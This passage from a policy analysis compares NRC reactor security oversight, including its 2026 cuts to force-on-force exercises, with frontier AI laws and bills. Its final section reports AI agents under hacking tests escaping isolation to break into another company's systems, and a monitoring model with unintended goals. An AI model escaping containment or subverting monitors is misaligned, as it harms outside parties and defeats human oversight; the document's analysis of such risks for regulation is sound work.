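A month later, the agency's staff proposed going back to two NRC-run exercises, both in a single visit. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), they argued that a single exercise might end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one line of attack, and that inspectors would have to come back if something went wrong with it. Some companies called the proposal a step backward that would increase oversight.

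The commissioners rejected this part of the staff's plan. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the April 2 memo recording their decision, keeps the single NRC-run exercise until the current cycle ends in 2028. After that, the company will run one exercise and the NRC will only observe it. According to Lyman, the staff had not offered the commissioners this option.

| | Through 2025 | 2026–2028 | After 2028 |
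|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises every three years | Two, run by the NRC | One run by the NRC, and one run by the company and inspected by the NRC | One, run by the company and observed by the NRC |
| Who writes the scenario | The NRC | The company, if it wants to, using targets and attack routes the NRC chooses | Not settled; the staff's plan is due by June 2028 |
| Mock attackers and laser gear | Provided through the NRC | Provided through the NRC | No longer provided through the NRC |
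| Verdict | One of four categories | None under the new approach | None |

Under the new approach, a lost exercise is also no longer treated as a violation. Inspectors can still cite specific failings, and the company has to correct the weaknesses. But the staff acknowledged that the annual report to Congress would have to change, because the NRC would no longer decide who won. Congress and the public would lose the yearly count of ineffective exercises, which is the only simple public measure of whether the guards can do their job.

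The staff also plan to cap how difficult a scenario can be. Each ability the attackers use would score points, and a scenario's total could not exceed a set limit. The nuclear industry is developing the scoring method, and the staff will review it before the NRC adopts it. At the invented plant, the guards had 30 seconds to spare when the attackers split into two groups, but they lost when an insider also unlocked a door. If a cap ruled out that combination, the plant would pass, although 10 CFR 73.1 allows it. The staff want the cap because they consider overly complex scenarios unrealistic, but they recognized that people might conclude the exercises no longer test the full threat.

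The exercises would no longer include some tactics. One is entry through "unattended openings", narrow passages that cross a security boundary, because the staff find it hard to simulate fairly. Inspectors would look for those weaknesses in other ways.

### Fewer hours, fewer inspectors

The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) describes the new program as keeping the same goals with about half the resources. Staff estimated that inspection hours at each plant would fall from 287 a year to between 149 and 170, a cut of 41 to 48 percent.

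That comparison uses the old program's normal hours but the new program's minimum. The old minimums add up to 216 hours, and inspectors had been working to minimum requirements since mid-2025. Compared with 216 hours, the staff's proposal was a cut of 21 to 31 percent. The commissioners then removed one of the two proposed exercises, which saves about 32 more hours every three years. So a large part of the reduction had happened before the commissioners voted.

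The new procedures took effect on July 1, 2026. Resident inspectors, who work at the plant full time, now spend 16 to 24 hours a year checking daily security operations. They aren't security specialists, and the NRC staff planned to give them limited training. Specialists from the regional offices spend about 64 hours a year on the rest of the physical security program. Cybersecurity inspections now take place every three years instead of every two, even though they produce most of the findings. The staff believe owners now comply better with the cybersecurity rules, but conceded that the NRC might find problems later if owners did not report them.

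FedScoop reported that the agency has also lost staff at an above-normal rate and that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. In the April memo, the commissioners told the staff to find ways to use security specialists outside security oversight.

Lyman lists the abolition of the Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response among the year's changes. The office had combined security oversight, emergency planning and contacts with the police and intelligence agencies. The NRC can still inspect security without it, but no senior manager will have security as their main job, so the agency can more easily trade security off against licensing work.

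### The case for company-run exercises

Jeremy Groom, then acting director of the NRC's reactor office, told Nuclear News that companies know their plants better than the NRC does, so their involvement would make the scenarios more realistic. He also thought that dropping the labels would end a win-or-lose mentality and let both sides focus on learning. The agency would still choose the target. The Nuclear Energy Institute similarly argued that oversight should emphasize better defenses instead of "pass/fail" outcomes.

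This argument has some merit. If a company is cited for a violation when it loses an exercise, it has a reason to dispute the exercise rules instead of admitting that its guards were in the wrong place. The staff also pointed out that companies already write the scenarios for their own emergency drills, under NRC review.

The emergency drill is a poor comparison, however, because it simulates events such as pump failures, while a mock attacker has to try to outwit the guards. A company that both plans the mock attack and trains the guards can, without any dishonesty, choose attacks it has already thought of. Its managers also know how much it would cost to fix each weakness.

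The NRC had evidence of this problem. It reports that a working group on exercise tactics, which finished about ten years ago, identified "proficiency issues" in company-run drills and suggested new guidance to address them.

Good past results also support the change less than they seem to. The NRC said the change "reflects the strong safety and security already in place", as reported in Oil & Gas 360's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*. But plants built that record while preparing for attacks that the NRC planned and scored. The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines, but a decline will be harder to notice without verdicts or the agency's own exercises.

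### Does the decision break the law?

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) quotes Lyman's view that company-run exercises create conflicts of interest that violate Congress's mandate. He compares the exercises to a professional wrestling match.

Section 170D is less clear than he suggests. It requires the Commission to conduct "evaluations" that include exercises, but does not specify who must run the exercises. The NRC could argue that it conducts an evaluation when its inspectors choose the target, approve the scenario and watch the mock attack. The conflict of interest clause also largely lets the Commission decide how to address a conflict.

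There are also good arguments against the NRC's position. Congress passed section 170D a few years after the industry had proposed exactly this kind of self-test, so it probably meant to prevent it. The NRC's staff read the law that way until recently. The NRC's *Proposed Rule* (2022), on security for advanced reactors, described the exercises as ones that "the NRC conducts pursuant to Section 170D". The change in scoring may be an even bigger problem for the agency. Evaluations under the statute are meant to assess whether a private guard force can defend the plant, and it is hard to see how the NRC can do that while declining to say whether the guards succeeded.

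The agency's lawyers had no legal objection to the staff's February paper, but that paper proposed two NRC-run exercises, so their view does not cover what the commissioners decided. The Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges should not defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law, so a court would now interpret section 170D itself. It would still respect discretion that Congress expressly gave the Commission, as in the conflict of interest clause. The critics seem to have the stronger case on the law's purpose, though the NRC's reading of the wording also seems defensible.

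### Executive Order 14300 and the NRC's independence

The commissioners wrote that their decision was consistent with the goals of Executive Order 14300, which also led to the June 2026 proposal to relax the security rules. The order also directed the NRC to revise its whole reactor oversight program. The NRC cut safety inspections by about 38 percent in the same period. In Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026), NRC Chairman Ho Nieh described the safety changes as a way to "right-size" oversight and reflect the industry's strong record.

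The president's influence goes beyond the order. In June 2025, three weeks after signing it, he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, and the others know he could dismiss them too.

Still, the executive order is only part of the explanation. The Nuclear Energy Institute had wanted company-run exercises since the 1990s, and the commissioners approved the first cut in NRC-run exercises under the previous administration. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed with support from both parties, Congress also told the NRC to look for more efficient ways to inspect. And when the staff recommended two NRC-run exercises in a paper written to carry out the executive order, the commissioners chose to go further.

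Future changes to the oversight program will get less attention. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the commissioners have decided that such changes are generally no longer policy matters for them to vote on. The staff will make the changes and notify the commissioners, sometimes in unpublished notes. The commissioners also told the staff to work out how to broaden regional inspectors' skills so that inspectors can move into licensing work as the agency's focus shifts.

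Even supporters of nuclear power have reason to worry about this. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance considers the NRC's independence and staffing vital to the industry, its customers and the public. An NRC that moves staff from inspection to licensing on the president's instructions is returning toward the conflict of roles that discredited the Atomic Energy Commission.

### Writing a test into law

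Since Congress enacted Section 170D in 2005, NRC managers have not been able to end the mock attacks on their own, as they could in 1998. Even the 2026 decision kept an exercise at every operating plant every three years. Section 170D protected the requirements that Congress spelled out, such as the interval and the report, but the NRC weakened the parts left to its judgment, including who plans the attack, who plays the attacker and whether anybody declares a result.

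A legislature that wanted to test the security of AI developers should therefore require the regulator's own staff, or contractors who do no business with the company being tested, to plan and carry out the attacks. The statute should also require the regulator to decide whether each attack succeeded and to publish how many tests companies failed each year. It should leave the methods open, because a list of hacking techniques would be out of date within months.

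A test at an AI developer could work much like a mock attack on a reactor. The regulator's team would try to copy a dummy file out of the company's network. The file would be as large as the real model weights and stored beside them. Nobody would be armed, so the company would not need a second guard force or advance notice, though a few executives would have to know so that the company did not report the test to the police as a real break-in. The staff who monitor the network would not be told, so the test would show whether they notice an intruder on an ordinary day.

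A statute requiring such tests works only if the regulator has people able to run them. Section 170D does not say how many inspectors the NRC must employ or how experienced they must be, and the agency is losing both inspectors and experience. An AI regulator would be even more vulnerable to losing staff, because the companies it tests could hire away its best hackers at several times their government salary. If the law charged developers fees and reserved the money for testing, it would be harder for a president or a budget committee to end the tests by cutting the staff.

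## How current AI laws and bills compare with the nuclear regime

No AI law in force requires a government team to stage mock attacks on a developer's defenses, as the NRC has done at reactors. Most other parts of the reactor regime have no counterpart in AI law either.

By early December 2026, three American states had passed laws aimed at frontier AI developers: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable models offered in Europe. The US government has only voluntary arrangements, namely an executive order from June 2026 and an accord that President Trump signed with six technology executives in September. Three bills in Congress would go further:

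- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in September 2025.
- Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026.
- Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026.

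The table compares all of these AI laws and bills with the reactor rules. A license here means permission that the government can refuse or take away. Protected information means a company's security details that anyone holding them must by law keep secret, as with Safeguards Information.

| Instrument | License | Defined attacker | Staff vetting | Protected information | Emergency orders | Government testing | Penalties |
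|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mock attacks, run by companies after 2028 | $372,240 a day; loss of license |
| SB 53 (California) | No | No | No | No | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Filing only | No | No | No | No | No | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Filing only | No | No | No | No | No, private audits | Up to $3 million for repeat violations |
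| EU AI Act | Notice only | Company's choice, in a voluntary code | In a voluntary code | Officials only | Commission can require a recall | Commission can test models | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| June 2026 executive order | No | No | No | No | No | Voluntary | None |
| White House accord | No | No | No | No | No | No, private audits | None |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No, but testing is a condition of release | No | No | No | No | Energy Department tests models | At least $1 million a day |
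| FRONTIER Act | Filing only | No | No | Officials only | Yes | No, private audits | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day and prison for defying an order |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Yes | Left to a new department | Left to a new department | Left to a new department | Yes | Yes | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of authorization |

### State laws: keeping your own promises

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the company manages catastrophic risks. The framework must also describe the cybersecurity that protects the weights of unreleased models. The company must follow its framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if it does not. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois law are similar, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's June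 2026 comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

None of the three sets a minimum level of security. Suppose one developer promises to keep out criminal gangs, and a second promises to keep out foreign intelligence services. If the second spends far more but falls slightly short of its promise, it has broken the law, while the first has complied with much weaker defenses. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise less. A reactor owner can't do this because the NRC must approve its security plan, but an AI developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the change within 30 days.

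Current AI laws also require little checking of developers. Illinois requires large developers to hire outside auditors, and New York and Illinois require them to keep the state informed about who owns them. California's SB 53 does not require regular inspections or audits.

The reporting rules leave a worse gap. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a "critical safety incident", but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state definitions generally depend on actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. If a thief had copied a model's weights but not yet used them, the company would probably not have to tell anyone, even though a warning would be most useful then. When a report is required, New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and California allows 15 days, or one day if lives are in immediate danger.

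The White House also opposes the state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president cannot override state law this way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A court or Congress could still override the state laws.

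### Europe: a real duty in general words

The EU AI Act is the only law in the table that is in force and directly requires a company to be secure. Article 55 requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

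Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity, which resembles the Atomic Energy Act's standard of "adequate protection." The NRC has spent half a century working out what that standard means at a reactor, while the European Commission relies on a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. A company that signs the code must name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The code also calls for background checks on staff who could reach unreleased weights, and for a report within five days of a serious breach such as the theft of weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it meets Article 55.

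The code comes closer to a design basis threat than anything in American AI law. However, each company writes its own description of the attacker, so two signatories can prepare for quite different attackers.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them, demand documents, test their models and require them to restrict or recall a model. The EU AI Act does not provide for mock break-ins, so an official could test a model thoroughly without learning how easily someone could steal it.

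### The June order and the September accord

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The government uses this access to assess national security and cybersecurity risks. The order does not require developers to protect their models' weights.

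The September accord, which the president signed with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, is also voluntary. It relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety and leaves room for later regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump has described the approach as "self-policing".

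The NRC made reactor owners' voluntary measures binding in 2002 by amending their licenses. AI developers hold no federal license, so making the accord binding would take a new statute.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: testing the model

The Senate bill would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy, which also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million a day.

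Officials would do the testing themselves, which is an advantage over private audits. But they would test what a model can do, such as whether it might escape human control or help an enemy, so a developer could cooperate fully while keeping its weights on a badly protected server. The program might also collect several companies' weights in one place, and the department would then have to guard a more attractive target than any single developer does.

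### The FRONTIER Act: private auditors and theft reports

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed federal proposal. It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and puts heavier duties on larger ones. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

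The bill would bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless they file a statement with the Commerce Department each year and pay a fee. This resembles the Atomic Energy Act's ban on possessing a reactor without a license, but the statement covers only the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts. Officials would have no power to reject a statement on the grounds of poor security. The penalty for operating without a statement would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is very little for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction.

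#### The security standard

Like the state laws, the bill would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of nonpublic weights. It would also have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security write minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days, which the state laws do not do. The under secretary might use this power to define an attacker, for instance by requiring every framework to protect against the SL4 attacker on RAND's scale. The bill does not call for this, though, and a court might decide that the minimum requirements can only set which topics a framework must discuss.

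The under secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 calculations but not lower it. If better methods made dangerous models possible with less computing, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

Under the bill's overall test, auditors would ask whether a very large developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A highly useful model could therefore pass with security that would cause a less useful one to fail. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, requires a plant's owner to provide adequate protection regardless of how valuable the plant's electricity is.

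#### Who checks

Under the bill, each large developer would hire an outside auditor every year to report on whether the developer follows its own framework. Very large developers would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough. The bill would therefore require licenses for auditors but not for developers.

Suppose a licensed verifier finds that too many engineers at a very large developer can copy the weights:

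1. It sends its report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company cannot soften the findings first.
2. The company has 14 days to explain what it will do.
3. The verifier has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
4. The company sends the government its response, including the verifier's opinion, within 30 days of receiving the report.

The verifier must report at least every six months. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a theft.

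The developer chooses and pays its auditors, and the bill tries to limit the resulting conflicts of interest. An annual auditor and its client could not have a financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the findings. A verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous. These rules are firmer than those Congress set for mock attacks on reactors. But only a handful of companies are likely to count as very large, and a verifier that loses one as a client may lose much of its income.

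The bill does not require mock attacks, but a verifier could include them in the methods it submits for the government's approval, and the under secretary could require them by regulation.

#### Reporting stolen weights

The bill's best security provision applies to every frontier developer, whatever its size. A developer would have to report any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, even if it caused no harm. An earlier draft, part of a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, would have allowed 15 days.

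This definition would close the gap in the state laws, but it may be too broad. Read literally, it covers an employee opening the wrong folder, so the government could receive many trivial reports. That would still be better than the NRC's experience, since its separate rule on reporting cyberattacks has never produced a notice.

Commerce officials could share incident reports only with colleagues who need them, and the verifiers' reports would be exempt from public records requests. These limits protect the government's copies, but they would not bind a cloud company or contractor that obtained a developer's network map. Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, binds anyone who holds Safeguards Information.

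#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An order could allow the work to continue if the company adopted specified security measures.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The company could request a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within thirty, but no court could intervene until the order became final, except on constitutional claims. Willful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

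These penalties are harsher than the NRC's, but the Secretary could act in fewer situations. A persistent general threat, the NRC's reason for its 2002 order, would not be enough. The Secretary also could not order every developer to fix a flaw in software they share without first finding an imminent catastrophic risk for each model. The bill would bar every other federal official, including the president, from halting a model because of such a risk by any other means.

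The Commerce Department is also a questionable choice. Its main purpose is to promote American business, so it would have the same conflict of roles as the Atomic Energy Commission. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report criticism from both parties over how the department has policed chip sales to China.

#### Overriding the states

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The three state laws mostly cover these same areas. Federal law also bars states from most regulation of reactor safety, but the NRC sets detailed requirements and uses its own inspectors in place of state regulation.

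### The Sanders–Casar bill: federal permission

Sanders and Casar's bill comes closest to the Atomic Energy Act. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

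After the pause, companies would need the department's authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026). The department would inspect each model and decide whether to approve its release. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Companies that broke the law could lose their authorization and forfeit assets, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

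The authorization to develop would matter more for security than the approval to release, because a thief can steal a model's weights long before the company sells it. A department with this power could bar a company from starting training until its defenses were ready, just as the NRC can bar a new reactor from operating. The sponsors' summary mentions "safe and secure development" but does not describe the attacker a company must defend against, or set out staff checks or rules for handling security details. The department would have to write all of these, under a secretary whom the president could dismiss at will.

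### What happens to the bills in January

None of the three bills has become law. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce them in the next Congress, but committees will have to start again.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 and has not become law. The House bill was referred to two committees on July 23 and had received no vote by early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that it had gained 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. The Sanders–Casar bill is still in committee.

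These bills have little time left. As of mid-September, no AI bill approved by a House committee over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lawmakers have since concentrated on chip export restrictions, which they may attach to the annual defense bill.

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump opposes most restrictions on the industry and can veto bills. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 senators from outside their majority. A bill with support from both parties therefore has a better chance than Sanders and Casar's. Even before the election, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie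 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described their bill as facing long odds.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted her changes. Her November 19 outline would let states keep laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. She had not released the full text by the end of November. The reported changes would not require developers to get a license, defend against a defined type of attacker or vet their staff.

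## Where the comparison between reactors and AI developers holds and fails

Reactor owners' security duties range from psychological tests to one-way network links, but the rules behind them share four features:

- A company may not run a plant without a federal license, and its security duties come with the license.
- The government defines how much danger the company must be ready for, such as the attacker in 10 CFR 73.1.
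- The company runs the program itself. It hires the guards, vets the staff, writes the plans and pays for them, but it follows federal criteria.
- People outside the company check the work, although the NRC now does less of this than it used to.

These features depend on one another. A company that runs its own security program has a reason to save money on it, so someone else has to check it. Inspectors need a standard to check against, and the defined attacker provides much of it. The company acts on their findings because the NRC can fine it or take away its license. California's AI law includes the company-run program but not the other three features.

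Congress could write all four into an AI statute, but how well they would work depends on facts about reactors that Congress could assume in 1954.

### A fixed plant and a file that can move

A reactor stays at one site for decades, so its owner can fence and guard it and inspectors can visit it. An AI developer may train a model in one data center and run copies of it in several others that belong to cloud companies.

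*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) treats this difference as decisive. Koonin, a former Energy Department under secretary, argues that nuclear controls work because bomb programs need large facilities and rare materials that inspectors can find, whereas model weights can be copied in seconds and training a model on rented computers looks from the outside like running a weather forecast. He also doubts that a regulator could keep AI companies under its authority. Banks accept supervision because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, but an AI developer could move abroad or publish its weights.

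Koonin's main comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for weapons programs that governments may be hiding. The NRC has an easier job, because it supervises companies that have applied for a license. A regulator that wanted to protect the model weights of the largest American developers would already know who those developers are. Koonin accepts part of this argument. He would let a government body see developers' internal safety records and require fixes, as long as nobody mistook this for control over AI worldwide.

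The largest AI developers are relatively easy to detect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that by 2030 a single training run could draw five gigawatts, enough for a city of a million people. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export rules, has between six and 59 manufacturers. Belfield would let only developers that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. This would give a regulator leverage over developers, much as charters give a bank supervisor leverage over banks. He concedes that his scheme would be much less convincing if better algorithms reduced the need for chips or if companies learned to spread training over many small sites.

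Moving abroad would be expensive too. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. If most of the data centers are in the United States, the company is unlikely to leave.

A developer can publish its model weights at almost no cost, and no security rule can protect a file that anyone can download. A reactor owner has no similar way to avoid its security duties. A law requiring developers to guard their weights would therefore also need to address developers that want to publish them.

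### Counting uranium, chips and copies

A regulator can't inventory model weights the way a fuel plant inventories its uranium, and some researchers propose counting chips instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that several treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium. One of those studies acknowledges that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

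Counting chips would help a regulator find out who can train a large model, but not whether someone had stolen the model's weights. The chip comparison therefore supports rules on who needs a license much better than it supports rules on guarding the weights.

### Harm at the fence and harm somewhere else

A successful attack on a reactor does most of its damage near the plant, and engineers can estimate the radiation dose at the edge of the site. They needed years to learn how to estimate the risk. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, describe the Reactor Safety Study that the NRC published in 1975. The study estimated the chances of core damage, radiation escaping the containment structure, and illness or death among the public. The NRC moved away from it in 1979 because its equipment data were uncertain and it left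 out causes such as earthquakes, but regulators in many countries now use its general method.

Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate of the harm from a stolen AI model, because it depends on who has the model, what they want to do with it and how well their targets can defend themselves. An AI regulator would therefore struggle to define adequate protection by the amount of harm it prevents.

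The design basis threat and RAND's security levels avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on an estimate of the harm, but the regulator must still decide which models need the expensive levels. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a government hazard scale, modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels for laboratories. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and federal agencies would publish it within six months. Given how long nuclear engineers took to produce reliable estimates, six months is probably enough only for a rough first version.

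Theft strengthens one argument for licensing. The *Common Dreams* article points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds assume that someone can pay for the damage afterward, which nobody could do after a catastrophe. This argument is stronger for a stolen model than for a reactor, because a reactor has a known owner with insurance, while a thief may be out of reach of any court. But it justifies strict rules only for models that could do catastrophic harm, so it depends on something like the hazard scale to identify them.

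### A private technology that changes within months

In 1954 companies owned no reactors, and a license let them into an industry that had been closed to them. AI developers already have their models, staff and customers, so a license requirement would restrict something they now do freely.

Companies accepted the burdens of the 1954 Act partly because they received so much in return. In The National Interest, de La Bruyère and Picarsic credit the Act's framework with helping the United States safely innovate and lead in commercial and military nuclear technology. The Act probably did help, but to offer AI developers a similar bargain, Congress would have to find something they want, such as one federal rule in place of many state laws.

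AI models also change much faster than reactors. Much of a reactor's equipment stays in place for decades, but OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and within months its much smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025).

The NRC is trying to speed up reactor licensing. In July 2026 it announced what it called its most comprehensive modernization of the process in decades (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades*, 2026). An April proposal for very small reactors could produce an operating license in six months to a year (Acharya, *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*, 2026). Even six months would be a long wait for an AI developer, because a competitor might overtake its model in the meantime.

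AI models change quickly, which is a good reason not to license them one at a time but a weaker objection to licensing the company's security. Buildings, networks, staff and access rules change more slowly, and the same defenses protect whatever model weights the company holds. A regulator could approve those defenses once and then inspect them regularly, as the NRC does with a plant's security plan.

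### Regulating models or companies

It is usually obvious whether a company has a power reactor. Most existing AI laws decide which models to cover by the number of calculations used in training, on the theory that more computing produces more dangerous abilities. Belfield defends this as a practical substitute. Regulators would prefer to measure the abilities directly, but developers often discover them only after training, when a thief could already have taken the model.

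Ball and Ramakrishnan think the substitute, a threshold on the computing power used in training, is getting worse. Developers have found that models perform better when they have more computing power to work through each question after training, and the threshold doesn't count this. Total training computation is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to include failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data. Companies would have a reason to favor definitions that kept them just under the threshold.

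They also reject a trigger based on dangerous abilities themselves, because a company that wanted to avoid regulation could simply stop looking for them.

They propose regulating companies instead, for example any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a company would be responsible for risks that a rule about models would miss, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages safety systems. They do not say how strict the rules should be, but they place nuclear regulation, with its licenses, constant inspections and personnel checks, at the strictest end of the range.

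Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right that a company could not easily escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. They argue that banking and labor law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt to hide would be conspicuous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to smaller firms. A company of forty people might spend $80 million and, using newer methods, match the best model of two years earlier. If that older model was dangerous enough to guard, so is the new one, but the company would be far below the $1 billion line. They admit that they don't have a very good answer for risks from models behind the frontier.

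A company's spending is a good guide to how much security it can afford but a poor guide to what it needs to guard. A reactor license avoids the choice between regulating the company and regulating what it guards, because it binds a particular company at a particular plant. An AI license might similarly cover a company and every system that holds its most capable models.

### When the developer's own AI is the intruder

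The design basis threat assumes human attackers, including someone who works at the plant. AI developers also face danger from the AI agents they use, which are programs that can write code and run commands with little supervision.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, and had meant to keep isolated, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had taken part. The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer could not reliably contain its own systems, but weaker evidence about how agents behave during ordinary work, because these agents were in a hacking test.

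Much of the reactor regime does not help with AI agents. An agent has no former employers to call, and a clean criminal record would mean nothing. The access rules work better. A developer could put every agent that can read the model weights on the same monthly access list as its staff.

Behavioral observation could be easier with agents than with people, because a computer can record every command. But a developer may use another AI system to review the records. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a case in which a company relies on a model to monitor its cybersecurity or detect disloyal staff, and the model has goals its developer did not intend. The NRC's rule that no single act may disable both of a plant's alarm stations suggests that a developer should not rely on one model both to do the work and to check it.

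The number of attackers to plan for is harder to estimate for an AI developer. The NRC based its assumptions about the size of an attacking force partly on past terrorist attacks. A developer can run thousands of copies of the same model, and a flaw in one copy is probably in all of them, so a regulator could not estimate the number from the history of human conspiracies.

In the July incident, the developer's systems also harmed someone outside, which is the reverse of a usual security breach. The reactor equivalent would be closer to a failure of the containment building than to a raid. An AI regulator would need rules for containing agents as well as keeping intruders out, and some measures would do both. For example, a limit on outgoing data would slow a thief and could also hamper an agent trying to reach another company's servers, but it would not stop an attack that needed only a few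 short commands.

### Proposals to license frontier AI

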